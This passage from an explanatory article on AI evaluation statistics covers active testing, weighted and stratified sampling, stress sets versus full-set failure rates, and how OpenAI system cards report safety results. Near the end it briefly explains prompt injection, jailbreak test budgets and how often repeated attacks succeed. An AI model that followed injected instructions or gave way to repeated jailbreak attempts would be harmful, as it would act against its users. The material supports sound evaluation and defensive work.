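The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues used a network's own uncertainty to choose the images, and the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because that uncertainty is low for mistakes the network makes confidently. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that makes different mistakes.

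### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

Failures that the surrogate confidently misses are dangerous because they carry the largest weights. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 items. A surrogate marks 100 items as suspect, including 40 of the failures, and misses the other 10. The evaluator makes 99% of the draws from the suspect items. A suspect item then has a weight of 0.1, and any other item has a weight of 90.

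With 100 draws, the evaluator will usually find no failures outside the suspect items and estimate a rate of about 4%. About once in 90 tries, one of the 10 scattered failures turns up, which adds 90 percentage points and raises the estimate to about 94%. The average over many tries is 5%, so the method is unbiased, but no single estimate is likely to be useful. In a typical run, the evaluator also can't tell from the data how unreliable the estimate is, because the apparent standard error is half a point when the true one is 9.5 points.

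The remedy is to make some of the draws from all the items with equal chances:

| Share of draws spread evenly over all items | Largest weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 points |
| 100% (simple random sampling) | 1.0 | 2.2 points |

Spreading a share $a$ of the draws evenly across all items keeps every weight at or below $1/a$. Kossen and colleagues also bound the weights by giving every item a minimum probability of being drawn.

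Guerriero and colleagues mix the two kinds of draw in their method, DeepEST. It makes 80% of its draws by looking for likely failures and the other 20% at random. They tested it on five combinations of network and image set, with 200 images per sample and 30 samples per method. One version looked for images on which the network had low confidence. Another also took into account how different an image was from the training data:

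| True failure rate | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Squared error against random: confidence | Squared error against random: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 times | 0.13 times |
| 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 times | 0.06 times |
| 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 19% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 times | 0.36 times |
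| 30% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |

In all five cases, the confidence version found the most failures but estimated the rate less accurately than random sampling. With only 30 samples per method, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a sevenfold increase in squared error is unlikely to be. The combined version found fewer failures but estimated the rate better than random sampling in three of the five cases. An evaluator who mainly wants examples to fix might therefore choose a different method from one who mainly wants a rate.

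Large weights probably explain some of this. When 20% of draws are random, one failure on an image that the method rated as safe can add about 2.5 percentage points to an estimate based on 200 images. For a network that fails 0.95% of the time, one such failure more than doubles the estimate.

### Active testing of language models

The approach has had mixed results with language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested versions of Llama 2 on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To save computation, they used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate, and didn't retrain it as results came in. On average, their estimates had 32% less squared error than estimates from random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked even when the tested model had 70 billion.

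The method did badly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Presumably the surrogate and the tested model confidently agreed on the right answers to the mislabeled items, so the method rarely drew those items and gave them large weights when it did. A wrong label would then have counted a correct answer as a heavily weighted error. Faulty items can therefore distort a weighted estimate more than a simple average.

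Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. The method is useful, but it can't detect a heavily weighted failure that the run didn't draw.

These tasks have a short list of possible answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the same weighted estimator to models that write out their answers. It failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks, even after they replaced the measure of uncertainty with one based on the meaning of the answers. They attributed this to the weights, because the surrogate was often confident on items where the tested model was not.

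They then switched to stratified sampling. The surrogate answered each question ten times, and the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how much those answers disagreed. They sampled at random within each group and drew more from groups where they expected results to vary more. With 70 graded answers, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, which cuts the typical error by about 15%. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers for the same precision.

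This method samples each group nearly in proportion to its size. The allocation rule multiplies a group's size by a number between 0.75 and 1.25, so apart from rounding, no item is more than 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as any other. The gains are modest, but a surrogate's mistakes can't do much harm. A stress set could serve as one of the groups.

### Finding a weakness and confirming it

An evaluator may want to know which kinds of item a system fails, as well as how often it fails overall. Searching many kinds of item for the highest failure rate is another form of selection, so the rate it finds will be partly luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, deal with this by searching one half of the tasks and measuring the failure rate on the other half.

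They compare *workflows*, different ways of running the same model as an agent. Their procedure looks for kinds of task on which the best workflow loses its lead:

1. Divide the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping all runs of a task together.
2. On the discovery half, search for a rule that gives more weight to tasks where the lead shrinks. The rule can use only what is known before a run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required.
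3. Freeze the rule. Repeat the search on resampled discovery tasks to see whether it finds similar rules.
4. Apply the frozen rule to the confirmation half and compare the workflows again, with error margins wide enough to cover every planned claim.
5. Report the outcome of every planned claim, including those that failed.

The researchers tried this on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which agents use tools to help a simulated user. They ran each task twice with each of three workflows. On the 40 discovery tasks, the model Qwen3-8B did best with a workflow that adds a plan and a checking step, succeeding 3.75 percentage points more often than with the basic workflow. On the 40 confirmation tasks, the difference was 0.0 percentage points.

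A gain of 3.75 points is three more successes in 80 runs, so it could easily have been luck. The second half doesn't rule out a true gain of that size, because the difference measured there had a standard error of 7.9 points. A true gain of 3.75 points fits that result almost as well as no gain. The researchers would have needed about 1,400 confirmation tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

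They had even less chance of confirming a weakness on a particular kind of task, because uneven weights waste data. The *effective sample size* of a weighted sample is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If a rule puts all its weight equally on 20 of 40 tasks, for instance, the effective size is 20. Xu and colleagues simulated how often their more cautious test would confirm a true ten-point disadvantage:

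| Confirmation tasks | Effective sample size | Chance of confirming the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 40 | 14.5% |
| 200 | 100 | 40.3% |

Their study was close to the first row, so we can learn very little from its failure to confirm any weakness. The search also didn't settle on a consistent rule. The highest stability score was 0.37, below the 0.60 the researchers had required in advance. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did best with a different workflow and led to different rules, and the researchers again confirmed no weaknesses.

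The unweighted failure rate in the confirmation half also estimates the full-set rate, because nobody kept or dropped tasks in that half based on their results. The weighted rate estimates how often the system fails on the kind of task that the rule favours.

The same precaution applies when developers search for the best prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, by several of the same researchers, tested two automatic prompt-search methods with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When the researchers scored the best prompt on the same questions they had used to choose it, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

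That range probably overstates the part due to luck. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt partly at random, where a prompt that scores 10 points higher is only about 10% more likely to be picked. It is therefore close to the average score of all the shortlisted prompts, which the best prompt should beat even without luck.

The paper also reports a fairer comparison, in which the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten such splits. Scores that reused the same questions were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. A difference that small can still change a decision. For Mistral v0.3, tuning seemed to raise accuracy in mathematics from 16.9% to 17.4% in one setting, but the score on held-out questions was 16.3%.

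### Subsets chosen to match the full set

An evaluator can choose a subset that would have given the right score for earlier systems, instead of drawing items at random. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* does this for coding agents. The researchers group tasks by whether a recent version of the agent passed or failed them, then choose the tasks in each group on which the agent's recorded steps were most typical. Running 10% of the tasks, chosen this way, gave a median error below 5% and cut the cost by about 90%.

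Most of the improvement came from grouping tasks by past results. Sampling at random within these groups lowered the median error by 31% to 51% compared with simple random sampling. Choosing the most typical tasks lowered the average error by only another 3% to 11%. Its main benefit was avoiding unlucky draws, with a worst error 38% to 46% smaller than that of a bad random draw.

A subset like this isn't drawn at random, so it has no useful inclusion probabilities. Most items have no chance of being chosen, as with a stress set, and the evaluator can't calculate a standard error from the results. The estimate is right only if the chosen items still represent the rest when the new system is tested. That is plausible after a small update to the same agent, but less so for a new agent that fails for different reasons.

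The number of earlier systems also matters. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes BestRand, a method that builds a subset from the results of only five models. It did better than more complicated methods when few models were available, and about as well as the best of them with hundreds or thousands. Its estimates were worse when the models used to check the match were all weak.

New models' scores seem harder to predict than old models' scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models' results to choose a few benchmarks that would predict scores on the rest. On HELM Lite, a collection of language-model benchmarks, every selection method predicted new models' scores less well than those of models held out at random, once the researchers adjusted for the new models' different average score. The study split the models into old and new only once, so the size of the effect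 is uncertain.

Strong reference models help most when the new model is stronger than they are. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that removing the strongest reference models harmed its predictions much more than removing the weakest. A little data from the new model also helps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's scores on many benchmarks from older models' scores, and found that testing the new model on a few benchmarks improved the predictions more than adding more old models did.

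### Predicting the items that nobody ran

Item-difficulty models fill in the missing results with predictions. In the simplest one, the *Rasch model*, each item has a difficulty $\beta_i$ and each AI model has an ability $\theta$. The chance of failure depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta_i)}}.$$

The evaluator works out each item's difficulty from the results of reference models, estimates the new model's ability from a few items, and then uses both to calculate that model's chance of failing each item in the full set.

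Suppose a full set has 700 easy items with a difficulty of −2, 200 medium ones at 0, and 100 hard ones at 2. A new model fails 73% of the hard items, which implies an ability of 1. It should then fail 27% of the medium items and 4.7% of the easy ones, for a full-set rate of 16.0%.

Stress results alone can't give the full-set rate, so this estimate, which uses only results from the hard items, also relies on an assumption. The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model, so success on hard items implies a low failure rate on easy ones. If the new AI model fails 10% of the easy items, its full-set rate is 19.7%, and results on the hard items can't reveal the error.

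Difficulty is also hard to estimate for the items that a stress set leaves out. If every reference model always passes an item, the data show that it is easy but not how easy. The best-fitting difficulty is then minus infinity, which predicts that no model will ever fail the item.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a Rasch model to place new models on a scale built from nine reference models. They ran each reference model 40 times on every candidate item and kept an item only if at least one reference model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. These items are good for measuring ability, but they don't represent the full set, because the filter removes items that all nine models nearly always pass.

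Wang and colleagues also assume that the abilities of the nine reference models cover the range of the models they will test, though they acknowledge that future models may fall outside it. For such a model, their system writes new items that the model passes about half the time, and uses the reference models to place those items on the scale. This extends the scale toward the new model's ability, but the difficulties still come from the reference models, so the method still assumes a shared order.

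An evaluator can use the predictions without relying on them. Let $\hat p_i$ be the predicted chance of failure on item $i$, from any model. The evaluator averages the predictions over the full set, runs a random sample, and adds a correction for how wrong the predictions were:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D}\frac{y_i - \hat p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the predicted failure rate averages 16% over the full set. In a random sample of 100 items, the predicted number of failures is 18, so the sample is a little harder than the full set. The model actually fails 22. The predictions were 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 16% + 4% = 20%, compared with 22% from the sample alone. This estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the evaluator made them without using the sampled results. It is more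 precise than the sample alone when the predictions are good, but can be less precise when they are bad.

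## How should the two rates be reported?

An evaluator who estimates both rates should publish both, because people use them for different decisions. An engineer checking whether a repaired weakness has come back needs the stress rate, measured on the same items with the same grader as before. A researcher measuring how common a failure is within a benchmark, or comparing how often two models fail on it, needs the full-set rate.

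Neither rate is enough for a company deciding whether to release a model, which has to estimate how much harm the model will do in use. Write $T$ for the number of requests in a month and $h_x$ for the harm done by one failure on a request of kind $x$. With the shares $w_x$ and failure chances $p_x$ defined earlier,

$$\text{expected harm} = T \sum_x w_x\,p_x\,h_x .$$

The shares have to come from a sample of real traffic.

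### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI publishes stress rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on "Production Benchmarks", a set of long conversations, because recent models were close to perfect on OpenAI's older test. It described the conversations as representative of production data but deliberately more challenging. A reader could easily have mistaken the failure rates for those in ordinary use.

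The wording was clearer three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the conversations as "challenging examples" from production data and states that error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI has repeated this caveat in later cards, including the one for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI reports the share of safe responses, and subtracting that from 100% gives the failure rate. The next table shows GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rates in two different cards, along with GPT-5.5's:

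| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 card | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April 2026 card | GPT-5.5, April 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Violence | 7.0% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Harassment | 25.3% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Hate | 16.1% | 19.2% | 13.2% |
| Extremism | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |

Comparing the first and last columns would be misleading. The April card, which includes both models, shows almost no change on nonviolent illicit behaviour and an improvement on violence. The two columns would instead suggest that GPT-5.5 cut failures by 95% on the first and doubled them on the second. OpenAI warns in its newer cards that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

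### Is the caveat enough to compare models in one table?

OpenAI's caveat covers the level of the failure rates, but not whether the comparison between columns is fair. That depends on which models' failures OpenAI used to build the benchmarks. In the cards, OpenAI identifies them only as "existing models" or "past models", except for the bias test, where it names GPT-4o-mini.

On harassment, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 21.0% of the conversations and GPT-5.5 failed 17.8%, a relative drop of 15%. If OpenAI built the set from the failures of much older models, neither model has a special disadvantage. But if it added GPT-5.4's failures before testing GPT-5.5, selection could explain the whole improvement. In the earlier example, selection made a successor appear to fail 34% less often when it had only exchanged some weak spots for others.

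Selection can also enter through the text of a conversation. OpenAI says its hard conversations are typically very long, with earlier turns that contain bad behaviour from past models. The tested model therefore has to break out of a pattern that another model started. This is a useful test of recovery, but models may differ in how well they recover from bad behaviour by their own model family, so readers need to know which models wrote those turns.

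The April table also omits set sizes and intervals, which makes some differences look more important than they are. GPT-5.5's extremism score of 0.925 matches 49 passes out of 53, and the extremism scores in the August 2026 card also fit a set of 53. If the set has 53 conversations, GPT-5.5 failed four that GPT-5.4 passed. If the two models had the same underlying failure rate, an exact paired test gives a 12.5% probability of a split at least that uneven, so the rise in the failure rate from 0% to 7.5% could be chance.

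GPT-5.5's hate score was lower than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It left the published score unchanged and explained the error in a footnote. But it doesn't report whether the same requests also counted against older models. If they did, correcting only GPT-5.5's score would favour the new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that it includes scores for earlier models to show relative performance, so OpenAI intends readers to compare the columns. For one test, the card also gives a warning that readers need when making that comparison. The test uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attackers whom OpenAI had instructed to beat past GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI notes that this is expected because it designed the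 prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's lead on this test is therefore partly a result of how OpenAI created the prompts.

Half of those prompts came from what OpenAI calls a held-out attacker, meaning one it had not used to generate Astra's training data. That half tests whether training against some attacks protects Astra from others. The older models are still at a disadvantage, because both halves of the set were meant to defeat them.

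### Two numbers for one behaviour

OpenAI also estimates failure rates on ordinary traffic for some of the same behaviours. It takes a broadly representative set of ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the final response, and grades the result automatically. For harassment, the estimate was that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate OpenAI's policy, before any other safeguards. The failure rate on the challenging conversations was about 320 times as high.

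A month earlier, OpenAI reported a corresponding estimate of 0.0466% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose failure rate on the challenging set was about 450 times as high. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the stress rate fell by 15% while the traffic estimate rose by 20%. These opposite changes support the earlier doubts about using a fixed divisor. They don't show that harassment became more common, because OpenAI drew the two traffic samples from different models' conversations and calls the method experimental.

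OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) pairs the two kinds of number more directly. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. It tested the old and new versions on over 1,000 hard conversations in each of three areas, which it had selected as likely to draw bad responses. It also estimated the change in real traffic:

| Area | Failures on hard conversations, old version | Failures on hard conversations, new version | Reduction on hard conversations | Reduction in real traffic |
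|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of all messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If its detection is accurate, ChatGPT failed in this way on no more than about 100 messages per million, even if it responded badly to every such message. Someone who saw only the first row's hard-set results would think that ChatGPT had mishandled nearly three in four conversations about severe symptoms.

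A reader who applied the 89% reduction to real traffic would expect 11 of every 100 past failures to remain, but OpenAI's traffic estimate is 35, more than three times as many.

Selection against the old version could explain why the reduction was larger on the hard conversations in two of the three areas, but OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures it used. False positives could also explain it, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding rare conversations means accepting some. If 27% of the old version's flagged responses in traffic were false positives and the new version produced the same number of them, a true reduction of 89% would appear as 65%.

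The gap can also run the other way. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared GPT-5's main model with GPT-4o on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The score on a fixed set of conversations improved by 64%, while the prevalence of sycophancy in early tests on live traffic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

OpenAI's traffic figures for sensitive conversations give only the relative change, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of the relevant responses, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. A developer that reports a reduction should also publish the starting rate.

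### When the two numbers disagree

Sometimes the stress rate gets worse while the measured behaviour in use does not. GPT-5.1 Thinking's safe-response score for emotional reliance fell from 0.812 to 0.785 on the hard conversations, but in live tests OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that the model improved on its predecessor. The small drop on the hard set may be noise, or the model may have become less likely to start an unhealthy pattern but slightly worse at breaking out of one.

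A larger disagreement appeared in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on simulated conversations about self-harm was 9.9%, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in live testing and said it would investigate the disparity.

Live tests can easily miss an increase in such rare failures. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in a million. If the model's failure rate on those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in a live test of a million messages would rise from 5 to 10. Chance could easily hide that difference. A developer in this position should publish the live test's result and the number of relevant conversations in it, and treat the rise in the stress rate as a reason to collect more.

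### Benchmarks that mark their filtered items

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) separated filtered from unfiltered items in *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions from models. They tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on that model. Their headline result combines the two groups. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

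*TruthfulQA* names the model used for filtering and labels each question as filtered or unfiltered, so anyone can score the two groups separately. But the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what kinds of question GPT-3 tended to get wrong, so those questions are also likely to be hard for it. The benchmark leaves out the questions they dropped, so neither group gives the failure rate on everything they originally wrote.

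HealthBench is a better model for paired reporting, since OpenAI's recent cards give scores for both the full 5,000 conversations and the 1,000 in the Hard subset. The cards don't name the models that determined the selection. Readers can still work out the score on the other 4,000 conversations, assuming both published scores come from the same responses. If the full-set score is $F$ and the Hard score is $H$, the rest average $(F - 0.2H)/0.8$. These are the scores before OpenAI's adjustment for answer length:

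| Model | Full set | Hard | Other 4,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 30.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 21.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 | 27.1 | 58.4 |

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by a similar amount on Hard and on the rest. Sol improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by 5.8 points on Hard and hardly at all on the rest, so nearly all of its gain on the full set came from a fifth of the conversations. Sol's answers were shorter, which tends to lower these scores. With OpenAI's adjustment for length, Sol gained 8.5 points on Hard and 3.6 on the full set, which still suggests the gain was concentrated on the hard conversations.

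The length-adjusted scores give the same ranking on both sets for all five models in the GPT-5.5 card and all four in the August card. Either set would have been enough to rank these models, but only the paired scores show where Sol improved.

Both scores depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 and 40.1 in March 2026, but it got the lower scores in the table a month later, after OpenAI updated its implementation of the benchmark. The drop on Hard is larger than the change between most successive models, so a report should include the grader version and the run date.

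### An example report

In the following invented report, an evaluator tested three models, two of which supplied the failures, and used a different attacker for measurement than for selection.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | Kept every item that Model A or Model B failed, with one run each |
| Reference systems | Model A, version of 3 March 2026; Model B, version of 12 May 2026 (both marked †) |
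| Full set | 1,000 prompts |
| Stress set | 160 of those prompts |
| Selecting runs reused to measure rates? | No; all three models had fresh runs in June 2026 |
| Items run for each model | All 160 stress items and the same random 300 of the other 840 |
| Attacker | X for selection; Y for measurement, from a different company; Y never refused |
| Verifier | Model V, version of 1 February 2026, for both selection and measurement |
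| Check on the verifier | Two people rated 100 answers without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with their joint verdict on 92 |
| Check for faulty items | Reviewers read 50 passed and 50 failed items without knowing which were which; none was faulty |
| Deployment rate | Not estimated |

| Model | Stress failures | Failures among the other 300 | Stress rate (95% interval) | Estimated full-set rate (95% interval) |
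|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A † | 88 of 160 | 6 of 300 | 55% (47% to 63%) | 10.5% (8.7% to 12.3%) |
| Model B † | 96 of 160 | 9 of 300 | 60% (52% to 67%) | 12.1% (10.1% to 14.1%) |
| Model C | 40 of 160 | 27 of 300 | 25% (19% to 32%) | 11.6% (8.6% to 14.5%) |

† The evaluator used this model's failures to choose the stress items.

The full-set rates come from the two-stratum estimate described earlier. For Model A, the rate is 0.16 × 55% + 0.84 × 2% = 10.5%. The intervals are approximate and treat the items as a sample from a larger pool of similar items.

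Model C fails less than half as often as the other two models on the stress set, but about as often as they do on the full set. Readers can see why from the mark beside Models A and B. Model C's weaknesses show up in the other 300 items, and someone who wants to improve it should start with its 27 failures there.

Even a single sentence can include both rates and the selection rule, as in "Model A failed an estimated 10.5% of the full set, and 55% of the items that it or Model B had failed before."

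### Objections to reporting both rates

One objection is that the evaluator has to run and grade items outside the stress set. In the example, sampling reduces this work from 1,000 items per model to 460. For reference systems, the full-set rate may take no extra work, because the evaluator already ran them on every item to select the stress set. Those runs give a valid full-set rate as long as nobody drops the passes.

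The objection is stronger for failures collected from a product, where the only full set is all the traffic. At a rate of 0.056%, finding 30 failures takes about 54,000 responses. An automatic grader can read that many, but if it wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, it will add about 54 false alarms to the 30 real failures. People can then check the flagged responses, which number fewer than 100. They should also read a random sample of the rest, since the grader will miss some failures.

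Another objection is that a low full-set rate can reassure people when they should be worried, which is a serious concern if a single failure can do great harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 100 million users, that would be 150,000 people. Reporting expected counts along with percentages makes it harder to overlook how many people are involved. For the most severe harms, a developer should also decide in advance which failures would stop a release, however rare they are.

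An average rate is especially misleading when attackers can keep trying. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts on one automated prompt injection test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 500 tries would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. For its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a given budget. It is better to add the rate for repeated attempts than to withhold the full-set rate, which wouldn't solve the problem because a stress rate is also an average.

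Evaluators can publish the selection rule and the names of the reference systems while keeping the items private. The last objection is that publishing the rule helps developers tune their models to the stress set, but knowing that an evaluator kept every item that Model A or Model B failed is not much help without the items. If the full set is public, a developer can already look for hard items by running its own models.

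Developers can tune to a test without knowing how its items were selected. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI states that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so the results don't show how well the model resists new attacks. Publishing the selection rule makes such tuning easier to detect, because another evaluator can apply the rule to new items. Suppose a model's failure rate drops from 55% to 10% on the published stress set but stays near 50% on a new set chosen by the same rule from similar items. The developer has probably fixed the published items but not the underlying weakness. The full-set rate alone might not reveal this, because the full set includes the published stress items and its failure rate would fall too.
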